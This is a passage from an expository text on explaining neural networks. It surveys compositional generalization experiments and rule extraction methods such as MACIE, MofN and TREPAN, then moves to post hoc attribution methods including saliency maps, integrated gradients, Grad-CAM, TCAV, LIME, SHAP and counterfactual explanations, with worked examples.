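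### Putting the argument to the test

Experiments can provide evidence about the third step, that networks lack reusable parts. In *Generalization without Systematicity* (2018), Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni trained networks to translate commands such as "walk twice" into sequences of actions. Their dataset, SCAN, has about 20,000 commands built from a tiny vocabulary by strict rules. When they tested the networks on a random fifth of the commands, the best ones got over 99% right. They then held back from training every command that combined "jump" with another word. The networks saw "jump" by itself and many commands such as "walk twice" and "run twice", but the best network correctly translated only 1.2% of the new commands, such as "jump twice". In another test, the action sequences were longer than any in training, and the best score was about 21%.

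These networks behaved much like someone with a phrase book, as the third step predicts. But they were small recurrent networks, which read one word at a time, and they were trained only on one artificial language, so the result is now mainly of historical interest.

Lake and Baroni got a very different result in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network* (*Nature*, 2023). They kept a standard transformer architecture but changed the training. The network went through 100,000 short episodes, each with a new made-up language in which one word might stand for a red circle and another might mean "repeat three times". In each episode, it received a few examples and had to carry out new instructions. Because the meanings changed every time, the network could not store them in its weights and had to learn how to work out what words meant from examples and combine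 them.

On the same test, 25 people gave the systematic answer 80.7% of the time, and the network gave it 82.4% of the time. Lake and Baroni were not aiming for a perfect score, because they had included typical human errors in the training. When trained in a similar way on SCAN, the network was over 99% accurate on the "jump" test but got all the longer sequences wrong.

This is strong evidence against the third step if that step means that an ordinary network cannot behave systematically. The people's scores are also weak evidence against the first step, since people are far from perfectly systematic in an unfamiliar language. The experiment does not test the fourth step, because test scores cannot show whether a network implements symbols or only approximates them.

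With help, large language models did better on long sequences. In *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022), Zhou, Schärli and colleagues showed a model 14 worked examples of how to break a SCAN command into simpler ones and solve them in order. It then got at least 99% right, even on the long sequences. When they prompted it simply to reason in writing before answering, it got 16%. The written text held the parts and the order in which to combine them, so this success provides little evidence about whether the network's internal representations have parts.

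Two papers from 2025 come closer to answering that question, using networks trained from scratch so that the experimenters knew which combinations each network had seen. In *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization*, Redhardt, Akram and Schug found that more data and larger networks were enough for success on new combinations, provided the training examples covered enough of the possibilities. In the networks that succeeded, a weighted sum of internal activity could recover the separate components of the task. This counts against the third step more directly than test scores do, although a network may not use the components that an experimenter can read out. Researchers have also reported symbol-like mechanisms inside language models.

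*The Coverage Principle*, by Chang, Park and colleagues, studied transformers that had to combine two facts to reach an answer. The training data they needed grew at least as fast as the square of the number of items, and making the model 20 times larger did not reduce it. When one input affected the answer by two routes, the transformers formed different internal states for the same intermediate result in different contexts, rather than a single one they could reuse. Smolensky's network similarly has one pattern for coffee in a cup and another for coffee in a can. A symbolic explanation with one symbol for that intermediate result could give the right answers and still misdescribe the steps. This is a problem for the fourth step's assumption that a network either implements symbols exactly or has none.

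## Extracting rules from trained networks, from 1988

Builders can train a network without interviewing specialists, but the network has no rules to print when a user types WHY. By 1988 Stephen Gallant, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, had built expert systems that used a network as their knowledge base and still justified their conclusions with if-then rules. Other researchers then tried to turn whole networks into rules that people could read.

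### If-then answers from a table of weights

Gallant (1987), in *Automated Generation of Connectionist Expert Systems For Problems Involving Noise and Redundancy*, tested the idea on an invented factory that makes lemonade from hydrogen, oxygen and lemons. The task is to diagnose which of eight faults has occurred, if any, from eight gauges that are each wrong between 5% and 25% of the time. Someone writing rules by hand would have to decide whether one alarming reading from a hydrogen gauge is enough for a diagnosis, and what to do when other gauges contradict it. Gallant only listed the readings that each fault would produce on perfect gauges. The training program then introduced random errors into these readings and adjusted the network's weights, which took about a minute. The trained network diagnosed about 81% of noisy cases correctly, compared with 51% for always choosing the most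 common answer.

Gallant's program, MACIE, could draw conclusions from such a network before it had all the readings. His small example has three possible diagnoses. A reading counts as +1 if true and −1 if false, and the diagnosis with the highest total wins. So far, the program knows only that Reading 2 is true:

| Diagnosis | Constant | Weight of Reading 1 | Weight of Reading 2 | Weight of Reading 3 | Total so far |
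|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | 2 | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| 2 | −2 | 2 | −1 | −5 | −3 |
| 3 | 1 | 3 | 3 | −4 | 4 |

Diagnosis 3 leads Diagnosis 2 by 7. Because the two have nearly the same weights for the missing readings, each of those readings can change the gap by at most 1, so the program rules out Diagnosis 2. Diagnosis 3 leads Diagnosis 1 by only 3, and Reading 3 could change that gap by 9, so the program prompts the user for Reading 3. It then chooses Diagnosis 1 if the reading is true and Diagnosis 3 if it is false.

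The program can use the same arithmetic to justify a diagnosis with a rule. When Reading 3 is true, the program chooses Diagnosis 1 whatever the other two readings are, so the rule is "if Reading 3, then Diagnosis 1". When Reading 3 is false, it chooses Diagnosis 3 only because Reading 2 is true, so the rule must include both conditions. Gallant found it amusing that the program produced rules when its knowledge base contained none.

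Such a rule is faithful to the program's behaviour, because no value of the readings it omits could change the answer. Researchers later proved guarantees of this kind for networks with several layers. But the rule does not describe the program's process, which consists only of adding and comparing. Gallant also made detecting a hydrogen fault count 20 times as much in training as recognising a healthy factory, so the weights combine the strength of the evidence with the importance of the fault. A rule drawn from them does not separate the two, a weakness Clancey had already found in MYCIN's certainty factors.

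### Reading rules off the weights

MACIE justified one conclusion at a time. Other methods extracted rules from whole networks, and by 1995 there were enough of them for Robert Andrews, Joachim Diederich and Alan Tickle to publish a survey classifying them. A decompositional method derives rules for each unit separately from the network's weights. A pedagogical method doesn't use the weights and instead learns rules from the network's outputs for many inputs. An eclectic method combines the two, for instance by using the weights to decide which inputs to try.

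The simplest decompositional method searches for sets of inputs that push a unit's sum past its threshold whatever the other inputs are. In the two-of-three unit, any two warning signs are enough, so the search recovers the lender's original three rules, one for each pair. The set of all three signs also passes the threshold, but the method discards it because the shorter rules already cover it.

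In a network with several layers, the program does this for every unit and chains the rules together. The method assumes that each unit is almost fully on or almost fully off. The size of the search is a bigger obstacle, because each additional connection doubles the number of possible sets. Towell and Shavlik (1993), in *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks*, limited the search and still obtained more than 300 rules from each of two networks that classified DNA sequences.

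They noticed that many of these rules differed only in which of several interchangeable conditions they listed. Their own method, MofN, looks for rules of the form "at least M of these N conditions". It compresses the lender's three rules into "if at least 2 of a, b and c, then refuse", which is shorter and closer to what the unit does.

Towell and Shavlik illustrate the method with a unit that has seven inputs:

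1. Group the inputs whose weights are close together. Here, four weights average 1.1 and three average 6.1.
2. Replace each weight with the average for its group.
3. Remove any group that cannot affect the answer. One heavy input and all four light ones add up to 10.5, while two heavy inputs add up to 12.2. The threshold lies between these totals, so the light inputs never matter.
4. Hold the weights fixed and retrain the thresholds, to repair any damage from the earlier steps.
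5. Write each unit as a rule that compares a weighted count of conditions with the threshold.
6. Where possible, replace the arithmetic with plain counts. Here the result is "at least 2 of the three heavy inputs".

The extracted rules depend on how close two weights must be to count as a group. Towell and Shavlik set the limit at 0.25. If training had given the lender's unit weights of 2.1, 1.9 and 2.4, the first two would form a group and the third would stay separate. The method would then produce two rules, "if a and b, then refuse" and "if c and at least one of a and b, then refuse". Together they give the correct answer for all eight combinations, but a reader could think that a new job plays a special part in the decision, although its extra weight never changes an answer.

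The method also had an advantage because its networks began as rules. Towell and Shavlik started with biologists' rules for recognising promoters, the places on DNA where a cell starts to read a gene. They translated these rules into a network, with large weights for the stated conditions and small weights for everything else. The original rules recognised none of the 53 promoters in the data. After training, the network did much better, and the error rate of the extracted rules was statistically indistinguishable from the network's. They admitted that the extracted rules were "somewhat murky", though far easier to follow than the network's 3,000 connections.

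The units also got their names from the biologists' rules. Towell and Shavlik assumed that training had not changed what the units meant, and the trained networks they inspected mostly supported this. The units of a network trained from random weights have no such names, so a decompositional method would produce rules about "unit 14", and someone would still have to work out what unit 14 responds to.

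### Learning a tree from the network's answers

A pedagogical method avoids this difficulty by relating the inputs directly to the output. *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* (Craven and Shavlik, 1996) introduced TREPAN, a program that builds a decision tree to imitate a network. A decision tree is a series of tests in which each result leads either to another test or to a final answer. TREPAN never uses the network's weights, so it can also imitate other kinds of classifier.

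TREPAN first replaces the correct answers in the training data with the network's answers, since the tree should copy the network's mistakes too. In ordinary tree-building programs, every test divides the examples, so few examples reach the lower tests. TREPAN instead makes up new examples and runs them through the network. At a point in the tree reached only by applicants with a missed payment, it fixes a = 1 and draws every other feature at random, using the frequencies in the training data. In the published experiments, it considered at least 1,000 examples before choosing each test. But because it draws each feature separately, it may produce a 20-year-old who has held the same job for 30 years.

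TREPAN expands the tree wherever the possible gain in fidelity is greatest. To estimate this gain, it multiplies the share of cases that reach a point by the share of those cases for which the tree and the network give different answers. It then finds the best test on a single feature and tries adding conditions to it. For the two-of-three unit, the search might start from a alone, move to "at least 2 of a and b", and end at "at least 2 of a, b and c", which separates refusals from approvals perfectly. The finished tree needs only one test, while a tree that could check only one sign per test would need five.

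TREPAN ends a branch when there is 95% confidence that at least 95% of the cases there get the same answer. If the first 59 cases all get the same answer, that is enough, because a branch with more than 5% exceptions would produce such a run less than 5% of the time. The tree also stops growing when it reaches a size limit, which Craven and Shavlik set at 15 tests.

They compared TREPAN's trees with the networks and with trees that C4.5, a standard program, had learned directly from the data:

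| Task | Network accuracy | TREPAN accuracy | C4.5 accuracy | TREPAN fidelity | Tests in TREPAN tree | Tests in C4.5 tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 81.8% | 71.0% | 94.1% | 11.8 | 17.5 |
| Promoters in DNA | 90.6% | 87.6% | 84.4% | 85.7% | 9.2 | 11.2 |
| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1% | 91.4% | 90.3% | 92.4% | 10.0 | 155.0 |
| Congressional votes | 92.2% | 90.8% | 89.2% | 95.9% | 11.2 | 20.1 |

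TREPAN's trees were more accurate than C4.5's on all four tasks, although the difference on promoters could be due to chance. Learning from the network therefore seems to have produced more accurate trees than learning from the data alone. TREPAN's trees were also smaller, but each test could combine several conditions. The protein-coding tree had ten tests, which listed 36 feature values in all. Craven and Shavlik used these counts to estimate how easy the trees were to understand, and did not test the trees on readers.

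### Why high fidelity is not enough

A surrogate with 95% fidelity can still explain very little. If a network approves 95% of applicants, a surrogate that approves everyone matches it in 95% of cases but explains none of the refusals.

A surrogate can agree with the network on every test case and still use different features. Suppose that, in the lender's test data, the applicants with heavy debts are exactly those with new jobs. The two-of-three unit then refuses these applicants and no others, since only they have at least two signs. The surrogate "refuse if debts are heavy" therefore has 100% fidelity on this data. The applicant from the first section has a missed payment, heavy debts and a long-held job. The surrogate and the unit both refuse this applicant, but the surrogate's explanation leaves out the missed payment, without which the applicant would have got the loan.

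TREPAN's made-up examples offer some protection here. Because TREPAN draws debts and employment separately, it would query the network about people with only one of the two signs, and the answers would show that debts alone are not enough. However, it may use part of a small tree to describe how the network treats people who do not exist.

Surrogates can also fail on the very cases that people dispute. Towell and Shavlik's second task was to find the points where a cell cuts superfluous stretches out of a gene. On the training examples, their MofN rules agreed with the network 93% of the time overall, but only 31% of the time when the network was wrong, compared with 95% when it was right. For promoters, the rules matched the network's answer on only 10% of its mistakes. The 31% and 10% figures are based on few cases, because the networks made few mistakes on their training examples.

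Craven and Shavlik's results on new promoter examples imply something similar. The task has only two answers, so whenever the tree and the network disagree, exactly one of them is right. They disagreed on 14.3% of the examples and the network's accuracy was 3 points higher, so the network alone was right on about 8.7% of the examples and the tree alone on about 5.7%. The network was wrong on 9.4% in total, so the tree reproduced only about 40% of the network's mistakes. The same calculation for congressional votes gives 83%, much higher but still well below the tree's overall fidelity of 95.9%.

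One probable reason is that mistakes often fall on borderline cases, where a slight simplification can change the answer. Towell and Shavlik attribute the differences between their rules and the network mainly to the combined effect of many small weights that the rules omit. An applicant who contests a refusal usually believes the network has made a mistake, and a surrogate may be a poor guide to those refusals even if its overall fidelity is high.

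### An exact tree

Many modern networks can be converted into a decision tree that reproduces their outputs exactly. *Neural Networks are Decision Trees* (Aytekin, 2022) gives a general construction, which is easiest to follow for networks of rectified linear units, or ReLUs. A ReLU passes on its sum if the sum is positive and outputs 0 otherwise, so for any given input it is either on or off. As long as the same units are on, the network's output is a weighted sum of its inputs with fixed weights.

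The tree goes through a layer's units in order, testing whether each unit's sum is positive. The results determine which weighted sums of the original inputs to test for the next layer. Each branch ends with the formula that the network applies to every input that follows that branch. Aytekin extends the argument to networks with units whose output changes smoothly, but a single such unit would need infinitely many branches.

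Each ReLU can double the number of branches, so a network with d ReLUs can have 2<sup>d</sup> endings. A first layer of 64 units alone gives 2<sup>64</sup>, or about 18 billion billion. No input can reach some of these, and a program can remove them without changing any answer. For example, if x is already known to be below −1.16, a later test of whether x is below 0.32 is redundant.

Aytekin demonstrated this on a tiny network trained to calculate x² for values of x between −2.5 and 2.5. The tree had 16 endings, of which only five were possible. The network approximated the curve with five straight lines, which met at x = −1.16, 0.11, 0.32 and 1. These joins are not symmetrical around zero, which shows that the network had not learned that x² is the same for x and −x. The tree also showed how the network behaves outside the training range. Above x = 1, the network calculates 3.47x − 2.83,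 so for x = 5 it gives about 14.5 instead of 25. A surrogate fitted and tested only on the training range could have missed this error.

An exact tree gives the same output as the network on every input, and each of its tests corresponds to a unit in the network. It leaves out the intermediate values, because building the tree involves multiplying the weights of successive layers together. The tree is readable only when there are few inputs. With one input, each test is a simple comparison such as "x < 0.11", but with a thousand pixels, each test involves a weighted sum of up to a thousand numbers, and the tree is no easier to read than the weights. The same approach would turn the two-of-three unit into a tree with a single test, "is 2a + 2b + 2c greater than 3?", which is the same calculation the unit already performs.

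Later work has made exact trees take less computation to build, but has not made them easier to read. In *Efficiently Transforming Neural Networks into Decision Trees* (2025), Monke, Fresz and colleagues construct only the branches that the available data reach. This makes larger networks manageable, though the tree then has no branch for an input that switches on a new combination of units. They concede that people may find the trees too complex to understand, and instead use them to calculate a score for each input feature. Networks for images can still be too large for the method. In *Deriving equivalent symbol-based decision models from feedforward neural networks* (2025), Seidel and Borghoff trace the activity of units through each layer and build a tree from Smolensky's roles and fillers. They use worked examples and a prototype to argue that this extends to deeper networks.

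### Where extraction stands

Rule extraction now makes up a minority of the work that connects symbolic methods with neural networks. *Symbols and Neurons*, a review by Stan, Sciavicco and Napoletano published in July 2026, analysed 273 studies of symbolic explanation in deep learning from January 2017 to June 2025. Of these, 79 (29%) extracted symbolic descriptions from trained networks, 71 (26%) built symbolic knowledge into the training or design of a network, and 123 (45%) combined networks with symbolic components that help produce the answer. The last two kinds of work grew quickly after 2020, while extraction levelled off.

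These numbers show the mix of research better than its volume, because the reviewers considered only leading journals and conferences and used a program to pick about one in seven of 3,749 reports for closer assessment. They cite an earlier review by Ciatto and colleagues that had found 132 extraction methods. Some researchers who might once have extracted rules for a whole network also turned to the smaller task of fitting a simple linear model around one decision at a time.

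Rule sets and decision trees are still the most common form of symbolic explanation in the studies. Stan and colleagues warn developers about "surrogate drift", in which a surrogate stops matching its network. They also found that researchers evaluated their methods in many different ways, but seldom with human participants. Much of the evidence that people can understand what these methods extract therefore still comes from counting rules and tests, as Towell, Craven and Shavlik did in the 1990s.

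## Explaining a trained network from outside, from 2013

Rule extraction suited networks whose inputs already meant something to people, such as a missed payment or a letter in a strand of DNA. In 2012 Krizhevsky and colleagues used a deep network, meaning one with many layers, to set a record on ImageNet, a standard test in labelling photographs. The network took in pixels, and its error rate was 16.4%, against 26.1% for the runner-up. A year later Zeiler and Fergus complained in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) that there was still "little insight into the internal operation and behavior" of such networks. Extracted rules would not have helped much, because a rule such as "if pixel 4,012 is dark and pixel 9,300 is light, then dog" is no use to a reader even if it is true.

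Going back to readable systems had little appeal. *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) described classical expert systems as highly interpretable but not very accurate, and deep networks, some by then over 200 layers deep, as accurate but hard to interpret. Other researchers later disputed that more accurate systems have to be less readable. But *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) pointed out that people who already had an accurate network had a practical reason to keep it. A post hoc method could explain that network without retraining it, so post hoc methods became the main approach in explainable AI. Most of them explain one output at a time, and many need only the network's outputs or gradients.

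### Slopes at one image and along a path

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, started from an easy case. If a program scores an image for "dog" by multiplying each pixel by a weight and adding the products, the size of a pixel's weight measures how much that pixel matters. A deep network does not compute a simple weighted sum, but close to any one image it behaves almost as if it did, just as a short stretch of a curve is almost straight. If S(I) is the score for "dog" on an image I, then near a particular image I<sub>0</sub>

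S(I) ≈ w · I + b, where w = ∂S/∂I at I<sub>0</sub>.

Here w is the gradient, which has one number per pixel: the slope of the score as that pixel changes. To turn it into a picture, called a saliency map, a program takes these steps:

1. Run the image through the network and choose a class, usually the one with the highest score.
2. Use backpropagation to calculate the slope of that score for every pixel, leaving the weights alone.
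3. Drop the sign of each slope. In a colour image, keep the largest of the three colour values at each pixel.
4. Display the results as brightness.

The map shows which pixels need to change least to affect the score most. Simonyan and colleagues expected these pixels to lie on the object, and used the maps to draw boxes around objects in a 2013 contest. Their network had learned only from image labels, never from objects' positions, and its error rate was 46.4%. The winner, which had learned from positions, had an error rate of 29.9%. The slopes therefore contain information about where an object is.

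A slope is not a contribution, though. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, show the difference with a network that has one input and one ReLU, which outputs 0 unless its sum is positive:

f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

As x goes from 0 to 1, the output rises from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. At x = 2 the slope is 0, so a saliency map gives x no importance, even though only x could have produced the output. This breaks a requirement called "sensitivity", which says that if two inputs differ in a single feature and get different outputs, that feature must get a nonzero score.

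Their own method, integrated gradients, needs a baseline, an input that stands for the absence of information. For images they use a black picture. The program adds up the slopes along the whole straight line from the baseline x′ to the actual input x. The score of feature i is

(x<sub>i</sub> − x′<sub>i</sub>) × ∫<sub>0</sub><sup>1</sup> ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂x<sub>i</sub> dα,

where F is the network's output and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. In the example, x′ = 0 and x = 2, so the line passes through the points 2α. The slope is 1 for the first half of the line and 0 for the second, which makes the integral 1/2. Multiplying by the distance of 2 gives a score of 1, the whole change in the output. The scores always add up to F(x) − F(x′), a property called completeness. In practice, the program approximates the integral with between 20 and 300 evaluations of the gradient.

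Sundararajan and colleagues also required that two networks with the same output on every input get the same scores, however different they are inside. They did not want an explanation to depend on chance differences in training. The scores therefore depend only on how a network's outputs relate to its inputs, and cannot show which steps the network takes between them.

The original case for integrated gradients included claims that it was the only method with certain properties. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) reports that other researchers found counterexamples, then proves that each of four sets of axioms singles out integrated gradients within a class of methods. Users still have to choose a baseline, and their choice can greatly affect the scores. With a black baseline, x<sub>i</sub> − x′<sub>i</sub> is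 0 for every black pixel, so a black cat's fur gets a score of 0.

### Heat maps and concepts from inner layers

Grad-CAM uses a network's inner layers instead of its pixels. Image networks are usually convolutional, meaning that they apply the same small sets of weights at every position. Each set produces a feature map, a grid that records how strongly some pattern is present at each place. Selvaraju and colleagues use the last such layer, whose units tend to respond to larger things such as parts of objects, and whose grids still preserve location. The method has three steps:

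1. For a class c with score y, calculate the slope of y with respect to every cell of every feature map A<sup>k</sup>.
2. Average the slopes over each map's Z cells to get its weight, α<sub>k</sub> = (1/Z) Σ<sub>ij</sub> ∂y/∂A<sup>k</sup><sub>ij</sub>.
3. Add up the maps using these weights, and set negative totals to 0: L = ReLU(Σ<sub>k</sub> α<sub>k</sub>A<sup>k</sup>).

Suppose a map for pointed ears has a weight of 0.5 for "cat" and a map for floppy ears has a weight of −0.3. A cell with activity 4 in the first map and 2 in the second gets 0.5 × 4 − 0.3 × 2 = 1.4. Repeating this for every cell produces a coarse grid, 14 by 14 in the networks they used most, which the program stretches over the photograph as a heat map. The heat map shows the location of features that raise the score for the chosen class. Earlier pixel-level maps were nearly the same whichever class the user chose, even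 for a photograph with both a cat and a dog.

The method helped find a fault in a network that Selvaraju and colleagues had trained to tell doctors from nurses, using the top 250 search-engine images for each. The network did well on other images from the search engine but got only 82% right at test time. The heat maps were brightest on faces and hair. The researchers checked the training images and found that 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. They added female doctors and male nurses, kept the number of images per class the same, and retrained the network, which then got 90% right on a more balanced test. The heat maps showed only that the face and hair mattered, and the researchers inferred that gender was the reason. The retraining is therefore better evidence of a gender shortcut than the heat maps are.

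Kim and colleagues designed TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors), a method that measures the effect of a named concept. To find out whether stripes matter to a network's "zebra" score, a user collects one set of pictures of striped things and another of random pictures. The program runs both sets through the network and records the activity in one layer. It then trains a linear classifier to separate the two sets of activity, and takes the direction v at right angles to the boundary, pointing from "not striped" to "striped". This direction is a pattern over many units, like the distributed representations in Hinton's family network.

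For each zebra picture x, the program calculates how the score would respond if the layer's activity moved slightly in that direction:

S(x) = ∇h(f(x)) · v,

where f(x) is the layer's activity and h is the rest of the network, which turns this activity into the zebra score. The TCAV score is the share of zebra pictures for which S(x) is positive. If moving towards "striped" raises the zebra score in 90 pictures out of 100, the TCAV score is 0.9.

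Any set of pictures, even a random one, produces some direction. The program therefore repeats the procedure, typically 500 times with fresh random pictures, and rejects the concept unless its scores differ significantly from 0.5. In one layer, this check removed a high but spurious score for "dotted" in zebras. The concepts that passed included "red" for fire engines and "arms" for dumbbells, the latter from only 30 pictures. "Female" was highly relevant to aprons.

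Kim and colleagues also tried TCAV on a network that grades diabetic eye disease from 0 to 4. TCAV gave a type of aneurysm a high score for grade 1, although doctors associate it with grade 2. The network did often mistake grade 1 for grade 2, and the doctor they consulted wanted it to rely less on this sign.

TCAV depends on activity in a particular layer, so it comes closer to the network's internal process than pixel scores do. But a positive slope in the direction of "striped" does not prove that later layers use stripes as a separate step. The score also counts only whether each slope is positive, so a concept with a tiny positive effect on every picture gets a perfect 1. The user also has to think of the concept first. TCAV's main advantage is that it gives the answer in words. In an experiment with captioned photographs, 50 people used saliency maps to judge whether a network relied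 more on the picture or the caption, and they were right only 52% of the time.

### A simple model around one decision

LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations, treats the model as a sealed box. Like TREPAN, it runs made-up examples through the model and fits something simpler to the answers, but only around one decision. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, define the explanation of an input x as the simple model g that minimises

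Σ π(z) (f(z) − g(z′))² + Ω(g).

Here f is the model to be explained, z is a made-up example, and z′ is a list of which recognisable parts of x are still present in z. The weight π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²) shrinks as the distance D between z and x grows, and σ sets how fast it shrinks. Ω(g) is a penalty on complicated explanations. For a photograph, the steps are:

1. Divide it into patches of similar pixels.
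2. Make thousands of copies, each with a random selection of patches greyed out.
3. Run every copy through the model and record the score for the class in question.
4. Give copies that are closer to the original more weight.
5. Choose a small number of patches, such as ten, and fit a weighted sum to the scores.

The weights of this sum are the explanation. Each weight estimates how much the presence of one patch raises or lowers the score among altered versions of the same photograph. For text, the method uses words instead of patches.

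Ribeiro and colleagues describe two ways this can fail. First, the chosen parts may be unable to explain the model's behaviour. If a model labels any sepia photograph "retro", for example, greying out patches will not reveal that it depends on the overall tint. Second, the model may curve so sharply, even close to x, that no weighted sum fits it. The user can measure this second problem by checking how well g matches f on the made-up examples.

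LIME exposed a serious fault in a text classifier that distinguished posts about atheism from posts about Christianity. The classifier was right on 94% of the posts held back for testing, but LIME's explanation for one post listed words such as "Posting" and "Host", which come from message headers. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those were about atheism. On web pages about the two subjects, a classifier of this kind was right only 57.3% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

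In their best-known experiment, Ribeiro and colleagues built a bad classifier on purpose. They trained it to tell wolves from huskies on 20 photographs, in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 further photographs, it answered "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, whatever the animal looked like. The participants were graduate students who had taken at least one graduate course in machine learning. They saw ten of the classifier's answers, eight of them right. The two mistakes were a husky in snow and a wolf without snow. The researchers asked whether the students trusted the classifier to work well in the real world, why, and how they thought it told the animals apart. The students then saw the same ten photographs with LIME's explanations and answered the same questions again. Three independent evaluators judged whether each answer mentioned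 snow or the background:

| | Before the explanations | After the explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the bad classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or background as a possible feature | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

This is a large shift for such a small group. No comparison group looked at the photographs twice without explanations, so a second look may account for some of it. The case was also favourable, because the model had one crude fault that anyone could recognise in a highlighted patch. The result supports using LIME to look for such faults, but a sensible-looking explanation would not show that a model has none.

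### Sharing out the credit

LIME's choices of distance and weighting are rules of thumb. In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) wanted to derive the scores from stated principles, and they used a method from game theory. Lloyd Shapley had proposed it in 1953 as a way to divide a payment among players who earned it together. Each player receives the average amount they add to the payment when they join, taken over every order in which the players could join.

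In one example, three men answer 5, 4 and 0 questions correctly and receive $5 between them, because only the best result counts. If the first man joins before the second, he adds $5 and the second adds nothing. If he joins after the second, the second adds $4 and the first adds $1. On average, the first man gets $3 and the second gets $2. The third gets nothing in any order.

To explain a model, the features take the place of the players and the output takes the place of the payment. With n features, the score of feature i is

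φ<sub>i</sub> = Σ<sub>S</sub> [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)].

The sum runs over every set S of the other features, |S| is the number of features in the set, and v(S) is the output when only the features in S are present. The factor with factorials is the share of orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. Lundberg and Lee call their version SHAP, and show that only these scores have all three of the following properties:

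- Local accuracy: a starting value plus all the scores equals the model's output.
- Missingness: a feature that is absent from the input gets 0.
- Consistency: if the model changes so that a feature adds at least as much as before to every combination of the others, its score does not fall.

The proof applies to explanations that are sums of one score per feature. LIME's explanations have this form, so with its usual weights it must violate at least one of the properties. LIME's fitting procedure yields Shapley values if each made-up example with s features present gets the weight (n − 1)/[C(n, s) s(n − s)], where C(n, s) is the number of ways to choose s features out of n. This version, called Kernel SHAP, needs fewer runs of the model than averaging over orders does, which matters because n features form 2<sup>n</sup> combinations.

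The three properties do not define "absent", and most models cannot run with an input missing. Lundberg and Lee define v(S) as the average output over cases that share the known values in S. Since this average is hard to calculate, programs often draw values for the absent features as if they were independent of the known ones, which can produce impossible people, as TREPAN's made-up examples can. Programs can also replace absent features with a fixed reference value. These methods may give different scores even though they use the same formula.

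Principled methods can also disagree. Sundararajan and colleagues give the function min(x<sub>1</sub>, x<sub>2</sub>), with a baseline of 0 for both inputs and actual values of 1 and 3. Along the straight line from the baseline to the actual values, x<sub>1</sub> is always smaller and determines the output, so integrated gradients give x<sub>1</sub> a score of 1 and x<sub>2</sub> a score of 0. Shapley values average over both orders of changing the inputs from baseline to actual value. In either order, the second change raises the output from 0 to 1, so each input gets 1/2. Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference for either result "somewhat subjective".

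Lundberg and Lee also asked 52 people to divide the money in the story of the three men, and 30 others to divide the credit for a sickness score between two symptoms. SHAP's results matched their answers much better than those of the older methods did. This suggests that SHAP fits people's sense of fair credit in models simple enough to understand, but it doesn't show that SHAP identifies what matters in a large network. Researchers who work with formal logic later found functions for which even exact Shapley values are misleading.

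### What would have to change

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed explaining decisions with counterfactuals instead of scores. A counterfactual explanation names some features, their actual values, and other values that would have led to a different output if everything else had stayed the same. Ideally, it changes as little as possible. In their example, a lender tells a rejected applicant with an income of £30,000 that an income of £45,000 would have secured the loan. They wanted people to be able to understand a decision, contest it, and find out what to change next time. They thought the European Union's data protection law gave nobody a binding right to an explanation, but that companies should provide counterfactuals anyway.

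To find one, a program looks for the input x′ that solves

arg min<sub>x′</sub> max<sub>λ</sub> λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′),

where y′ is the desired output and d is the distance from the actual input x. This resembles training, except that the weights stay fixed and the input moves. The program starts from random values of x′, adjusts them to reduce the total, and raises λ until the output is close enough to y′. Repeating this from different starting points can yield several counterfactuals, which is useful because the nearest one may involve something the person cannot change.

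The choice of distance has a large effect. Wachter and colleagues trained a small network to predict law students' first-year grades from their earlier grade average, their entrance exam score and their race, coded as 0 for white and 1 for black. One black student had a grade average of 3.3, an exam score of 28.0 and a below-average prediction. The question was what would have to change for the prediction to be average:

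| Method of measuring distance | Grade average | Exam score | Race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared differences | 3.5 | 28.1 | −0.3 |
| The same, with race forced to be 0 or 1 | 5.3 | 28.9 | 0 |
| The same, with differences also scaled by each feature's spread | 3.4 | 33.4 | 0 |

The first answer includes a meaningless value for race, and the second includes an impossible grade average. They recommend a different distance, Σ<sub>k</sub> |x<sub>k</sub> − x′<sub>k</sub>|/MAD<sub>k</sub>, where MAD<sub>k</sub> is the median distance of feature k's values from their median. Dividing by MAD<sub>k</sub> makes a change of a given size count less in a feature that varies widely, and using absolute differences instead of squares tends to confine the changes to a few features.

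When race was restricted to 0 or 1, the counterfactuals for black students changed their race to white. This is direct evidence that the network's predictions for them depended on race. A counterfactual that leaves race unchanged is not evidence that a prediction was independent of race, because it describes only one way to change the result.

Wachter and colleagues compare their method with MYCIN's rules, which started from facts a person had supplied, such as an organism's shape. If one program went from the microscope image to the diagnosis, those rules could not explain how it interpreted the image, but a search for counterfactuals could still run on the image. However, image networks often change their answer after alterations too slight for people to notice, so the nearest counterfactual may look identical to the original. Wachter and colleagues consider the method unreliable for images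 until researchers can better describe what makes an image realistic.

### One applicant, several scores

The lender's two-of-three unit is small enough to calculate several of these explanations by hand. The example is again the applicant with a missed payment, heavy debts and a long-held job (a = 1, b = 1, c = 0), for whom the unit outputs 1 (refuse).

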